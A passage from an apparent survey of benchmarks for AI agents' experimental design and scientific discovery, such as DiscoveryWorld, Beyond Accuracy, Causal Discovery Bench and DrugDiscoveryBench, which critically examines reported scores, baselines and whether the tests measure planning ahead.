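Despite its name, Plan-and-Execute plans one step at a time and never has to consider what a step will make possible later, so its low scores are not evidence that planning is unhelpful. Jansen and colleagues sensibly chose this design because an agent can hardly write a full plan for a place it hasn't explored.

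The comparison with humans is also uneven. People saw an area of 24 by 16 squares and could take notes in a spreadsheet, while the agents' text usually listed only objects within three squares. But people had to walk everywhere. They averaged 2,111 steps on the Normal version of Space Sick, more than twice the agents' limit, but 1,958 of those were movement.

### Runs with newer models

Nobody appears to have published a score for a leading 2026 model on all 120 instances. Recent results cover a few themes or only the Easy tasks, and most come from researchers testing their own scaffolds.

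*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-5.4 on two themes, with 12 new instances of each version and 320 actions per instance. The table gives completion, knowledge and procedure scores for ReAct and for the paper's own scaffold, also called EvoBelief.

| | ReAct | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor Lab, Normal | 0% / 0% / 70% | 83% / 79% / 89% |
| Reactor Lab, Challenge | 0% / 0% / 65% | 58% / 63% / 84% |
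| Plant Nutrients, Normal | 42% / 17% / 77% | 75% / 75% / 82% |
| Plant Nutrients, Challenge | 50% / 0% / 78% | 83% / 33% / 85% |

GPT-4o with ReAct also failed every Reactor Lab instance in 2024, and it completed 60% of the Normal and 40% of the Challenge instances of Plant Nutrients. So GPT-5.4 was hardly better with the same type of scaffold. But GPT-5.4 had fewer steps and a cap of 3,072 tokens per reply, which leaves little room for long reasoning, so its runs probably understate what a current model could do.

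EvoBelief's scores show that the tasks are solvable within 320 actions, but they don't measure how well GPT-5.4 plans experiments. Ordinary code in the scaffold fits formulas to the readings, sets up the experiments and overrides the model's choice of action when a tested rule applies. Wang and colleagues also revised the Plant Nutrients version after it failed an earlier trial.

The highest completion rate comes from agents that had practised. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested GLM-5.3-Flash on 16 Easy instances. ReAct completed 7, and a scaffold that had first experimented on other seeds of the same themes and stored the rules it confirmed completed 15. Jansen and colleagues allow this kind of training, but the agent starts out knowing much of the procedure, so its score isn't comparable with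 those of agents new to DiscoveryWorld.

*CodeScientist* (2025) includes a smaller pilot that an AI research system ran and wrote up. In 50 episodes of the protein task, an agent that organised its findings as a network of facts had a higher procedure score than ReAct (0.29 against 0.12), but neither agent completed the task.

### Getting lost and forgetting

A low score in DiscoveryWorld may come from poor navigation. Jansen and colleagues added ten simpler tests of everyday skills to help distinguish problems with acting in the simulated world from problems with doing science. All three GPT-4o agents succeeded every time at holding a conversation with a colonist. But two of them never got through a house with doors, and the third did so in at most 20% of attempts. Jansen and colleagues conclude that the agents were competent at many components of discovery but couldn't put them together.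 That seems to overrate the agents' basic skills, given their poor navigation.

Hypothesizer's notes from a successful run of the protein task show how much effort the agent spent on navigation. It needed readings from five species and had two by step 15. It then measured a patch of grass it had mistaken for a pink animal, and didn't record a third species until step 150. It had all five readings by step 161 and named the right species one step later, then spent more than ten steps finding the flag it needed to mark its answer. Several of the "hypotheses" it listed as confirmed were about the controls, such as that the protein meter works on an animal directly in front of the agent.

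An agent may also repeat experiments because it has forgotten the results, which is a different failing from planning badly. The ReAct scaffold of 2024 showed the model at most its last 40 or so steps, so in a run of 1,000 steps the agent lost early measurements unless it repeated them in its later thoughts. In one RSI-Bench run, a rewrite that gave the scaffold a lasting memory and shorter observations raised its average on six practice instances from 0.10 to 0.32, with the same model. This evidence is only suggestive, because the rewrite changed several things at once and later versions gained much less on new seeds.

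Agents sometimes fail a task after making the discovery. In Wang and colleagues' first trial of Plant Nutrients, their system found the hidden rule on every Normal instance but completed none of the trial's six instances, partly because its plan didn't include planting the seeds and waiting for them to grow.

### Finishing without discovering anything

The reverse also happens, and Plant Nutrients shows why. Plants on Planet X grow only if the soil nutrients satisfy a hidden rule. The agent starts with a field of 12 seeds, some of which have sprouted, and must grow two more plants in a field whose soil it controls. It can measure the soil under a sprouted plant and copy all five nutrient levels. The copied soil satisfies the rule whatever the rule is, so the agent needs no hypothesis and no experiment. This probably explains how three scaffolds with GPT-5.4 completed 50% to 75% of the Challenge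 instances with a knowledge score of zero.

An agent can complete some other tasks by guessing. In the archaeology theme, it has to mark the oldest of three undated artefacts, so a random choice is right a third of the time. On the Easy version, GPT-4o with ReAct completed three of five instances with a knowledge score of zero, while earning only 27% of the procedure points.

Trying every possibility is harder in tasks that have many of them. People who couldn't work out the reactor formula sometimes tried one frequency after another, and Jansen and colleagues give this as one reason people scored lower on knowledge than on completion. In Wang and colleagues' runs, the right settings lay between 1,410 and 7,321 hertz, and the agent had to come within 2 hertz. Covering that range would take about 1,500 attempts, more than an agent's whole budget of steps.

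The chemistry theme has many possible mixtures too, but the rust on a test object shows how close each attempt is. The amount of rust left depends on the cosine similarity between the mixture a and the correct recipe r:

cos(a, r) = (a · r) / (|a| |r|).

If the recipe is one part of chemical A and two parts of B, pure A scores 0.45, pure B 0.89, an equal mixture 0.95, and the right mixture 1. The agent sees only rough grades of rust, but it can approach the right mixture by keeping whatever removes more rust, without a theory of why a mixture works. Jansen and colleagues intended this, and describe the task as exploration guided by a hill-climbing signal. The task belongs at level 3, with MLE-bench.

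### What a greedy experimenter would miss

Reactor Lab is a better test of experiment choice than its description as a regression problem suggests. In the Normal version, the agent knows the frequencies of two crystals. If the crystals differ in all five properties, the agent can fit a straight line perfectly to frequency against each property, but the five lines predict different frequencies for the next crystal. The agent can find out which line is right only by trying the predictions on the reactor.

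With five equally likely formulas, the first trial has an expected information gain of log₂ 5 − (4/5 × log₂ 4) ≈ 0.72 bits. All five are equally good starting points, and the agent needs three trials on average. A greedy experimenter therefore does as well as a planner. Wang and colleagues' system ran about four experiments per instance. A typical successful prediction was 6,172.69 hertz for a crystal whose reactor started at 6,173 hertz.

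There is also good evidence that DiscoveryWorld requires agents to collect new data rather than rely on memory alone. When Wang and colleagues gave their system a formula learned on other instances and didn't let it experiment, it named the right property but never the right numbers, and it completed none of ten instances. *ChemWorld* (2026) accordingly groups DiscoveryWorld with BoxingGym and other environments where agents move repeatedly between hypotheses, experiments and inference.

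DiscoveryWorld's claim to test a complete cycle is weaker for tasks that leave the agent little to choose. In the protein task, the agent has one meter and five species, and the obvious procedure is to measure every species. The order doesn't matter, and the agent could choose all its measurements before taking the first. The archaeology task is similar, although the Challenge version also requires the agent to realise that it can use artefacts of known age to check which radioisotope is reliable.

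Rocket Science contains a measurement that a greedy experimenter might never begin. To find the planet's radius, the agent can use Eratosthenes' method of comparing the angle of the sun at two places. The radius is

R = d / Δθ,

where d is the distance between the places and Δθ is the difference between the angles in radians. On Earth, 800 kilometres and a difference of 7.2 degrees give about 6,370 kilometres. One angle alone reveals nothing about the radius, like a test of one gene when survival depends on two. But the method is famous, and Jansen and colleagues expect agents to recall known experiments of this kind, so using it isn't evidence of planning.

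Agents also have little reason to limit their experiments. Each action uses a step, and seeds take time to grow, but an agent loses no points for running more experiments than it needs. Human scientists averaged only 90 non-movement actions per task, while agents that can teleport have 1,000 steps. As in the eight-mechanism example, such a large budget hides much of the benefit of choosing experiments well. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the practised agent averaged 23 steps and ReAct averaged 62, but the completion score does not reflect this difference.

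The Challenge version of Space Sick is the task that a greedy agent, which always picks the most informative next experiment, is most likely to fail. The agent has to discover a new way to detect the mould before it can look for it, which resembles building an instrument. Only one of nine scientists solved the task, and none of the 2024 agents did. Jansen and colleagues didn't test a greedy agent, so nobody knows whether the task is hard because it requires looking ahead, because the right instrument is hard to think of, or because it takes so much walking around the colony, on which people spent thousands of steps.

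## Tests that isolate the choice of the next experiment

An agent can fail in DiscoveryWorld because it got lost on the way to an instrument, or in PaperBench because its code has a bug. Several other tests remove most of the navigation and coding. The agent chooses an experiment, a simulator returns the result, and the agent chooses again. This makes it much easier to see whether an agent chooses experiments well, but the tests only reward choosing well one experiment at a time.

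### BoxingGym and PhysGym

*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains ten small environments built from models that scientists use. In one, the agent chooses the ages at which to measure dugongs (large sea mammals) to work out how they grow. In another, it chooses where to measure a signal in order to find the source. The agent can run up to ten experiments.

Each environment is a probability model, so Gandhi and colleagues can estimate the expected information gain (EIG) of any experiment. They define an agent's regret as the EIG of the best of 100 random experiments minus the EIG of the experiment the agent chose. GPT-4o had the lowest regret of six models from 2024 and 2025. Qwen2.5-32B predicted well in some environments despite choosing less informative experiments, so accurate predictions don't necessarily mean that an agent chose its experiments well.

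Regret would be a bad score for a task where preparation helps. In the eight-mechanism example, building the instrument is the right first move but has an EIG of zero, so it would get the worst possible regret. This problem doesn't arise in BoxingGym because the agent can run every experiment from the start. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark ignores resource limits and fixes the type of experiment in advance. Two of the ten environments use a language model to simulate human participants. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) excludes them on the grounds that they test that model's preferences rather than an agent's ability to discover a mechanism.

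An agent may also skip experiments because it already knows the answer. Chen, Piękos and colleagues (2025) used 97 physics problems in *PhysGym* to measure how much this matters. The agent sets the input variables, sees the output, and has to find the equation that connects them. At the first of four levels, it gets a full description of the problem. The next levels remove the description, then the meanings of the variables, and finally their names, so that mass becomes something like "var_1".

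Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 66% of the problems with the full description and 31% with everything removed. OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 63% to 28%. In successful runs, Gemini's average number of experiments rose from about 11 to 21, and o4-mini's from 7 to 20. The models ran more experiments when given less information, but this only partly made up for the missing information.

On problems with ten or more variables, these two models succeeded only with the full description. PhysGym concludes that the models can't design effective experiments for such problems. That may be right, but a formula with ten variables is hard to find even with excellent data. PhysGym removes the need to code, but it still tests the choice of experiments together with their interpretation.

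### Twenty mechanisms and five experiments

*Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) separates the two almost completely. It lists 20 possible mechanisms for catalysis, in which one chemical, the catalyst, speeds up the conversion of another, the substrate, into a product. In some mechanisms the catalyst has to be activated first, while in others two catalyst molecules pair up or the product gradually disables the catalyst. The paper simulates 200 reactions, each with a hidden mechanism and its own rate constants.

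The agent gets five rounds, and each one works like this:

1. The agent picks the starting concentrations of substrate, catalyst and product.
2. The simulator runs the reaction and records noisy concentrations at six times.
3. A program fits all 20 mechanisms to all the data so far and gives the agent one number for each, the negative log-likelihood. A lower number means a better fit.
4. The agent says which mechanisms are still plausible and picks the next concentrations.

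The agent never sees the measurements themselves, and it doesn't have to name the right mechanism. A run counts as correct if the true mechanism has the best fit after the fifth round. Every agent therefore gets the same analysis, so one agent can beat another only by choosing better experiments.

Kuroki and colleagues compare the language models with three automatic methods. The first, a non-adaptive design, fixes five experiments in advance, spread as widely as possible over the available concentrations. The second, Bayesian optimization, uses earlier rounds to estimate which concentrations tend to leave the least uncertainty, but uses no information about the mechanisms. The third simulates 100 possible experiments under every mechanism, estimates the EIG of each experiment, and runs the one with the highest estimate.

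| Agent or method | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 47.0% |
| *Non-adaptive design* | 46.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 43.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.5% |
| *Bayesian optimization* | 42.5% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5% |

The tenth model, Mistral Large 3, scored close to Bayesian optimization. The simulation-based method beat every model.

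Kuroki and colleagues say that the top three models beat both baselines, but the evidence is much stronger for the first model than for the third. With 200 reactions, each percentage has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the difference between two percentages has a standard error of about 5 points if the runs are independent. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads the non-adaptive design by 14.5 points, or almost three standard errors. Claude Opus 4.7 leads it by 5.5 points, or about one standard error, which could easily be due to chance.

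The baselines are also fairly weak. Bayesian optimization did worse than the design that ignores all feedback, probably because it has so little data. Its first two experiments come from a spread-out design, so it has only two results from which to choose the third.

Another test makes Gemini 3.1 Pro's success harder to interpret. Kuroki and colleagues hid the definitions of the mechanisms, so the agent saw only the labels M1 to M20 and how well each mechanism fitted. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 44.0%, below that of the non-adaptive design, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's barely changed, from 61.0% to 60.5%.

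An agent that doesn't know what M7 is can't work out what M7 predicts. Gemini 3.1 Pro could still react to the fits and use general knowledge of catalysis, such as which concentrations are usually informative. Its lead over the baselines apparently doesn't depend on choosing experiments by predicting what each listed mechanism would do. Kuroki and colleagues caution that the test can't show how much such reasoning contributes when the definitions are available, since the model may have switched to a different strategy without them.

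### Grading the reasons for an experiment

Kuroki and colleagues also graded the reasoning that the models wrote before each choice. Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, gave 0, 1 or 2 points for each of four steps, and neither graded its own work:

- Belief update: does the agent list the mechanisms that the latest fits support?
- Hypothesis discrimination: does it identify how those mechanisms differ in detail?
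- Discriminative experiment design: does its experiment test that difference?
- Predictive reasoning: does it say what each mechanism would produce in that experiment?

For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro got full marks on every step of one attempt. It had narrowed the possible mechanisms to a few, including one in which the reaction needs a second substrate molecule and two in which the catalyst has to be activated. It proposed using very little substrate, and predicted that the reaction would nearly stall under the first mechanism but keep going under the other two.

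Mistral Large 3 listed much the same mechanisms and correctly noted that two of them differ in whether the activation can reverse. It then proposed adding some product, which has little to do with that difference, and predicted the result only vaguely. It got full marks on the first two steps and half marks on the last two.

Most models did well on the first two steps and varied more on the last two. Across the ten models, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the grade for experiment design and 0.74 with the grade for predictive reasoning, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This fits the idea that weaker models can understand the hypotheses but fail to design a good test of them.

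The design grade itself is less certain. Two chemists graded 60 of the traces without seeing the judges' marks, and Kuroki and colleagues averaged the grades by model. One chemist's ranking of the models agreed well with the judges' (a correlation of 0.82), but the other's agreed less well (0.58, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.88). The correlation between the two chemists' rankings was only 0.60. For predictive reasoning, all three correlations were above 0.85.

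The judges also graded only what the agent wrote, without seeing how informative the experiment turned out to be, so a persuasive argument for a poor experiment could get full marks. And a generally stronger model probably both writes better explanations and chooses better experiments, so the quality of the two could rise together even if neither improves the other.

Kuroki and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities with a prompt that told nine models to go through the four steps explicitly. The average grade for predictive reasoning rose for all nine. Accuracy fell for seven and rose for two, with changes between −5.5 and +4.5 points, none distinguishable from zero. The prompt clearly improved the written predictions, but there is no sign that it improved the experiments. The intervals extend roughly 8 points either way, so it might still help or hurt a little.

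### A reference that looks one step ahead

The simulation-based method performed best of those Kuroki and colleagues tested. It is greedy, meaning that it scores each possible experiment only by how much that experiment should reveal. The models have the same goal, since the prompt asks for "a single, maximally informative experiment" each round. Matching this method would have shown that a model chooses the next experiment well, but not that it plans several ahead.

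A planner might still do better than the reference, because some chemical experiments are informative only in combination. Suppose, to simplify, that either one catalyst molecule does the work or a pair does. If c is the concentration of catalyst and k an unknown constant, the rate is

kc for one molecule, and kc² for a pair.

A run at c = 0.1 gives a rate of 0.2, which fits both a one-molecule mechanism (rate = kc) with k = 2 and a two-molecule mechanism (rate = kc²) with k = 20. A second run at c = 0.2 can distinguish them, because the rate would be 0.4 under the first mechanism and 0.8 under the second.

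The first run is useful only because of the second, like testing one of two genes when survival depends on both. But choosing it takes no foresight, since almost any first run will do. After that run, a greedy experimenter can see that changing the concentration would be informative. The reference method works in much this way, taking its first experiment from a spread-out design and choosing greedily from then on.

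The reference isn't a perfect greedy method either, because it treats the best-fitting constants as exact, which saves a lot of computing. Nobody has run a multi-step planner on these reactions, so the gap between the best greedy method and the best possible method is unknown, though nothing in the task suggests that it is large.

### Changing one thing while holding the rest fixed

In Kuroki and colleagues' test, a program carries out the analysis and the agent can't run an invalid experiment. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) leaves more to the agent. In a simulation of the tests companies run on their websites, the agent has to work out which variables directly affect an outcome, and by how much. The variables have random names, so the agent can't use the names to guess the answer.

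The agent can spend its budget in two ways. It can observe cases as they are, which uses little of the budget, or run an experiment that sets chosen variables to different values in two groups and compares the results.

The difficulty is that a variable can affect the outcome through another variable. Suppose raising A by one unit raises B by 2, and raising B by one unit raises the outcome Y by 3. Then

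total effect of A on Y = direct effect + (effect through B) = 0 + (2 × 3) = 6.

An agent that changes A and lets B respond will see Y rise by 6 and may wrongly report A as a direct cause. If it holds B fixed while changing A, Y doesn't change. Liu and colleagues call an experiment controlled if it varies one candidate and holds the others fixed. Controls can also reveal a cause that an uncontrolled experiment would miss. For example, if A had a direct effect of −6, its total effect would be zero.

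Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually interpreted controlled experiments correctly. When Liu and colleagues gave it the results of a controlled experiment for each candidate cause, it identified exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 tasks. When they supplied results from uncontrolled experiments, it succeeded in 9 of 15, although it could have obtained better data. In another test, they showed the model the true causal diagram and asked only for the sizes of the effects. It ran no controlled experiments in 15 attempts.

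### What a larger budget bought

Liu and colleagues then gave an agent up to 125 times its original budget, and the share of tasks in which it found exactly the right causes rose from 17% to 78%. But it ran controlled experiments only at the largest budget, where just 15% of its attempts included one.

It improved mainly by testing more candidates. At the smallest budget, 90% of its errors concerned variables it had never tested. At the largest budget, it made only 16 errors. None concerned untested variables, and 81% concerned variables it had tested without holding the others fixed. An agent can get many tasks right without this control, because the total and direct effects are the same when no variable acts through another. Uncontrolled experiments caused only 1% of errors in tasks without indirect effects, compared with 44% in tasks with them.

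An agent can also do well legitimately without running controlled experiments. The simulation has no hidden variables, so the agent can make observations, which use little of its budget, and estimate direct effects by regression, a statistical method that adjusts for the other variables. With a few basic statistical tools, the agent did about as well on its original budget as it had on the largest budget without them. An agent that analyses data well can therefore pass much of this test of experimental design, which makes part of the benchmark similar to BixBench.

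In one of the paper's main results, Liu and colleagues attribute 94.5% of all errors to poor evidence and the rest to misreading good evidence. But they count a variable as untested if the agent assessed it only by regression, so an agent that misread a regression is recorded as having failed to experiment. The comparison with supplied evidence, 14 tasks against 9, is a better reason to think that designing experiments is the harder part.

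### A written procedure, and GPT-6 Astra

Two changes led the agent to run controlled experiments, though giving it more money didn't. One was a limit on how much data it could buy at once, which raised the share of attempts with a controlled experiment from 22% to 73%, and exact answers from 21% to 64%. The best limit was 7 cases, close to the 6.6 that a reliable comparison needs. Since a limit can only make purchases smaller, the agent had evidently been spending too much on single experiments and leaving too little for others.

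The other change added a five-step procedure to the prompt. With it, three models that had never run a controlled experiment on their own ran between 2.7 and 4.5 per task, and they found exactly the right causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of tasks.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without being told to and got every task right. Liu and colleagues conclude that instructions can give a model the behaviour but not the ability. Their results only partly support this. Two other models that ran controlled experiments without instructions scored 60% and 53%, and two of the three models that followed the written procedure scored higher than both. So for some models, the instructions supplied most of what was missing.

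A fixed recipe does almost as well as GPT-6 Astra, whose perfect score stands out among the models. Liu and colleagues wrote a program that screens the variables using observations, runs one controlled experiment on each candidate, and applies a standard statistical test. On the normal budget, it found exactly the right causes in 299 of 300 trials. An agent that knows this recipe doesn't need to use one result to choose the next experiment, let alone plan several ahead. With a fifth of the budget, the recipe succeeded in only 60 of 300 trials, so choosing experiments well could make more difference there.

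### Whether to measure the same thing again

An experimenter with a noisy instrument has to decide whether to try something new or repeat a promising result. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) studies this choice in a simulated protein laboratory called Wellocate. Each candidate is a string of four letters, and most of the 160,000 candidates don't work. The agent has 15 rounds of four measurements each, then names one candidate. Its score is that candidate's true value.

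Each reading is the true value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 7.3% of that value. Suppose two candidates have true values of 8.0 and 7.8. If the agent measures each once, it will rank them the wrong way round about 40% of the time. Averaging n readings divides the noise by √n, so with four readings of each, the error rate falls to about 31%. The six extra measurements take up a tenth of the budget, and the agent could have used them to look for a better candidate.

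Karim and Keon ran five models on an artificial set of candidates, called the grid, and on data from two real proteins with the names scrambled. They compared the models with simple scripts. One script remeasures its best candidate a fixed number of times each round and uses the other measurements to try one-letter changes to that candidate. The table shows the share of measurements each agent spent on repeats, followed by the value of its final choice. The best possible value is 8.76.

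| | Grid | Protein GB1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75%, 7.62 | 63%, 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94%, 7.70 | 92%, 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91%, 7.76 | 96%, 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44%, 7.67 | 19%, 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14%, 7.69 | 11%, 4.90 |
| Simple script | 24%, 7.87 | 1%, 6.09 |

On the grid, every model ended with a worse candidate than the script. The comparison somewhat favours the script, because Karim and Keon chose the script's number of repeats after the runs, to suit each set of candidates.

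Three models repeated measurements far too often, apparently because they ran out of ideas, though the logs alone could suggest that they were being careful. On GB1, DeepSeek V3.1 tried an average of 2.4 different candidates in a campaign of 60 measurements. Giving it a tidy summary of its earlier readings hardly changed how often it repeated measurements on the grid. But a list of ten untried candidates cut the repeats sharply, and on GB1 it improved the final choices of DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by more than three points.

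Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem. On the grid, it often chose a candidate it had measured only once. Karim and Keon replayed its campaigns, using the last round to check its top candidates. This recovered only about a quarter of the loss from choosing the wrong one, because by then dozens of candidates had a single reading each. Gemini sometimes used more than 16,000 reasoning tokens before a single round, so it reasoned at length about individual rounds without organising the campaign well.

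The right number of repeats also depends on the problem, so always confirming results, or never confirming them, will fail on some problems. On the grid, the ten best candidates have such similar values that noise easily hides the differences. On the two proteins, the ten best differ much more, and the script did best with almost no repeats.

### Choosing experiments where the hypotheses disagree

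These models chose their own experiments, but in *LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) the scaffold chooses them. A language model proposes several hypotheses, and ordinary code finds the experiment on which their predictions differ most. After each result, the system refits the hypotheses and repeats these steps. Once it is confident in one hypothesis, it chooses experiments that help determine that hypothesis's details.

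The tests covered physics laws that differ from the real ones, 57 problems about enzyme reactions, and 45 about networks of genes that switch each other on and off. The enzyme and gene problems form a new benchmark, ActiveSciBench. The main model was GPT-4o-mini, which was already old in 2026.

| | LLM-AutoSciLab | Best other method | GPT-4o-mini alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered physics laws | 67.6% | 24.5% | 6.5% |
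| Enzyme reactions | 35.1% | 31.6% | 0% |
| Gene networks | 31.1% | 6.7% | 0% |

The figures show how often each method recovered the correct law or the whole network. The strongest other method that chooses experiments needed 2.3 to 4.6 times as many experiments to match LLM-AutoSciLab.

Part of the saving comes from the system's better hypotheses and its software for fitting formulas to data. But the rule for choosing experiments also matters, because performance fell substantially on all three sets of problems when Kabra and colleagues removed only that rule. The rule is greedy, like the simulation-based method in Beyond Accuracy.

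On the easy enzyme problems, a standard Bayesian method recovered 78% of the laws and LLM-AutoSciLab recovered 56%. On the hard ones, which go beyond the textbook mechanisms, the Bayesian method recovered none and LLM-AutoSciLab recovered 43%. These results suggest that the language model helped mostly by proposing laws that weren't on a standard list. Ordinary code could then choose the experiments, much as in Bengio and colleagues' proposal for a Scientist AI. The simulators have no noise, so the system never had to decide whether to repeat a measurement.

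### Level 4 without level 5

These tests reach level 4 on the scale from the laboratory example, where the agent chooses the next experiment for what it will reveal. Beyond Accuracy is the clearest case, because agents' scores differ only because of the experiments they choose. Wellocate is partly at level 3, since the agent is looking for the highest score, but the agent's only reason to repeat a measurement is to learn more about a candidate.

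None of them requires level 5, because the agent can run any of the experiments from the first round and has no instrument to build. Simple rules also do very well:

| Test | A rule that doesn't look ahead | How the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| BoxingGym | Run the experiment with the highest EIG | Best by definition, apart from estimation error |
| Beyond Accuracy | The same, with an approximate EIG | Beats all ten models |
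| Causal Discovery Bench | Screen, then run one controlled experiment per candidate | Succeeds in 299 of 300 trials |
| Wellocate, grid | Repeat the best candidate and try its neighbours | Beats all five models |
| ActiveSciBench | Run the experiment on which the hypotheses disagree most | Best overall, as part of LLM-AutoSciLab |

The budget is the best argument that these tests involve some level 5. An agent in Causal Discovery Bench that requests 7 cases instead of 500 learns less from that experiment, and it gains only because it can run more experiments later. Making that trade is a real form of looking ahead. The agents that spent too much at once did it badly, and so did Gemini 3.1 Pro when it left dozens of candidates with one reading each.

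But an agent can handle this kind of trade-off by dividing its budget evenly among the candidates, without predicting the result of any experiment. Choosing the right instrument to build is harder, and none of these tests requires it.

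## Changing the plan or the feedback to see what agents depend on

A benchmark score shows how well an agent did but seldom what it relied on. Researchers can learn more by changing what the agent is given and measuring how much its score changes. Some have given agents an expert's plan, which the agents would otherwise have to work out. Others have let agents choose their own experiments and then hidden or scrambled the results, which the agents should need. This second method is called a feedback ablation.

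### An expert's list of steps

Scale Labs' *DrugDiscoveryBench*, built with Phylo, has 82 tasks from the early, computational stages of drug discovery. In one, the agent must name the top-ranked protein target for basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. It has to find candidates with a harmful variant linked to the disease, keep those that cells secrete or carry on their membranes, drop the tumour suppressors and rank the rest. Experts counted 3 to 12 steps per task, with an average of 6.3. The agent passes only if its final answer is completely right, and the best agent, GPT-5.5, passes 51.6% of the time.

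The developers then gave three agents a playbook for each task that listed the steps and the tools to use, but never the answer. At least one of the three agents solved 76 of the 82 tasks, and Scale Labs conclude that agents mainly lack high-level planning, not the ability to carry out the steps.

*DrugDiscoveryBench proves LLMs are not all you need for drug discovery* (Tu and Qu, 2026) compares this result with the roughly half of the tasks that agents pass on their own. That compares a single agent's pass rate with 76, the combined total for three agents. Without any playbook, at least one of the tested settings (a model at a given level of reasoning effort) had already solved 64 tasks. The fairer comparison is therefore between 64 and 76, a rise from 78% to 93%. It may understate the effect somewhat, because the 64 combines results from more settings than the three agents that got playbooks.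 The abstract of *DrugDiscoveryBench* (Akyürek, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives a total of 80 after agents re-ran the unsolved tasks with the expert's method.

Luck is unlikely to explain the gain. Agents tried each task three times in each setting, so dozens of attempts at the 18 unsolved tasks had already failed, and agents with playbooks solved at least 12 of them. However, success with a playbook is partly built into the benchmark, because before release the developers checked whether each task was solvable with its author's playbook and dropped tasks that they couldn't make robust.

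"Planning" is also a doubtful name for what the playbooks supplied. According to *Can Coding Agents Tackle Early-Stage Drug Discovery?* (2026), an early report on 66 tasks, the expert's method included which databases and filters to use, which is specialist knowledge as much as planning. The report's examples of failure raise the same doubt. In one task, three agents had to rank genes by their harmful variants linked to melanoma. All three restricted the first steps to melanoma but dropped the restriction at the last step and counted every harmful variant. A playbook would help here just by repeating the restriction.

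Another task, about Parkinson's disease, lists its steps in order, but all three agents failed because they made mistakes in carrying them out. Gemini chose the wrong gene at the second step, Claude applied a filter too early, and Codex misread "small molecules" and predicted how the body would metabolise a zinc ion. As on GeneBench-Pro, occasional slips could account for the scores, since 90% accuracy at each of 6.3 steps would give a pass rate of about 51%, close to the best agent's.

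So the experiment shows that agents lacked something that the playbooks supplied, and could do the work once they had it. Testing agents with a playbook that includes the databases but not the order of the steps would help to show which part mattered. ScienceAgentBench showed that expert advice doesn't always help.

The playbooks are plans for analyzing existing patents, protein structures and database records, and nothing the agent does produces a new measurement. In Scale's own summary of the project, *Can AI Agents Do the Work of Drug Discovery?* (Siegel, 2026), scientists decide what to pursue and what to do next.

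### Being told what to find out

A Minecraft study gives agents less than a plan, but its task is closer to experimental science. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes SciCrafter, a benchmark in which agents build circuits that light lamps in a required pattern. The circuits use redstone, the game's version of electrical wiring, and agents can press a button and watch what the circuit does.

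Language models get the basics of redstone right but often get the details wrong, and the details matter more as circuits grow. A signal has a strength of at most 15 and loses one unit per block, so it can't reach a lamp 20 blocks away on its own. A repeater restores the signal but also delays it. To light a distant lamp and a nearby one together, the agent therefore has to delay the signal to the nearby lamp by the same amount.

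GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all levelled off at about 26%. Zhou and colleagues then added help in stages, with these results for Gemini 3 Pro:

| Help given | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0% |
| Hints about what to find out | 52.5% |
| The hints and a "scientist" sub-agent | 64.0% |

A hint might name the direction of signal flow as something to investigate, without giving the rule. The main agent gives the sub-agent a question, such as how long a button stays pressed. The sub-agent runs controlled experiments to answer it, repeating each three times, and records the finding in a shared knowledge book with the evidence, the limits of the rule and an example of its use.

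Zhou and colleagues treat each gain as an estimate of what the agent was missing. By this measure, Gemini lost 26.5 points by not identifying what it needed to know, 11.5 by not discovering it, and the remaining 36 by failing to apply its knowledge. They conclude that applying knowledge is still the largest problem for every model, but that identifying what they need to know is becoming a major problem for the leading models.

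These figures are rough. Zhou and colleagues point out that a hint may also signal that exploration is needed, which could help whatever the hint's content. The sub-agent brings a template for experiments and a basic Minecraft wiki, so its 11.5 points don't measure experimental skill alone. The estimates might also change if the sub-agent were added before the hints.

The effect of the hints is still interesting because testing how far a signal travels doesn't light any lamps itself, and only helps the agent build a circuit later. Gemini's success rate doubled when it was told what to investigate, so it could evidently make good use of the answers but often didn't look for them. Perhaps it failed to see how useful the answers would be later, which would be a failure of lookahead. But it may have believed that it already knew how redstone works, in which case even good lookahead would have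 given it no reason to run the test.

### Scrambled results that made no difference

An agent that adapts its experiments to earlier results should do worse if those results are false. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested this with BioDiscoveryAgent, a scaffold in which a language model chooses which genes to switch off in human cells. The aim is to find hits, genes whose loss strongly affects something the biologists measured. In the IL2 dataset, for example, they measured the cells' production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal.

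Other scientists had already tested more than 18,000 genes, so instead of running new experiments, the program looked up the result for each gene the agent picked. The agent picked 128 genes in each of five rounds and saw the results so far after every round. In the scrambled version, Gupta and colleagues gave each gene another gene's result. The overall set of results stayed the same, but they no longer showed which genes were hits.

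Claude 3.5 Sonnet found the following numbers of hits, averaged over five runs:

| Dataset | True results | Scrambled results |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | 59.4 | 57.6 |
| IFNG | 78.8 | 79.4 |
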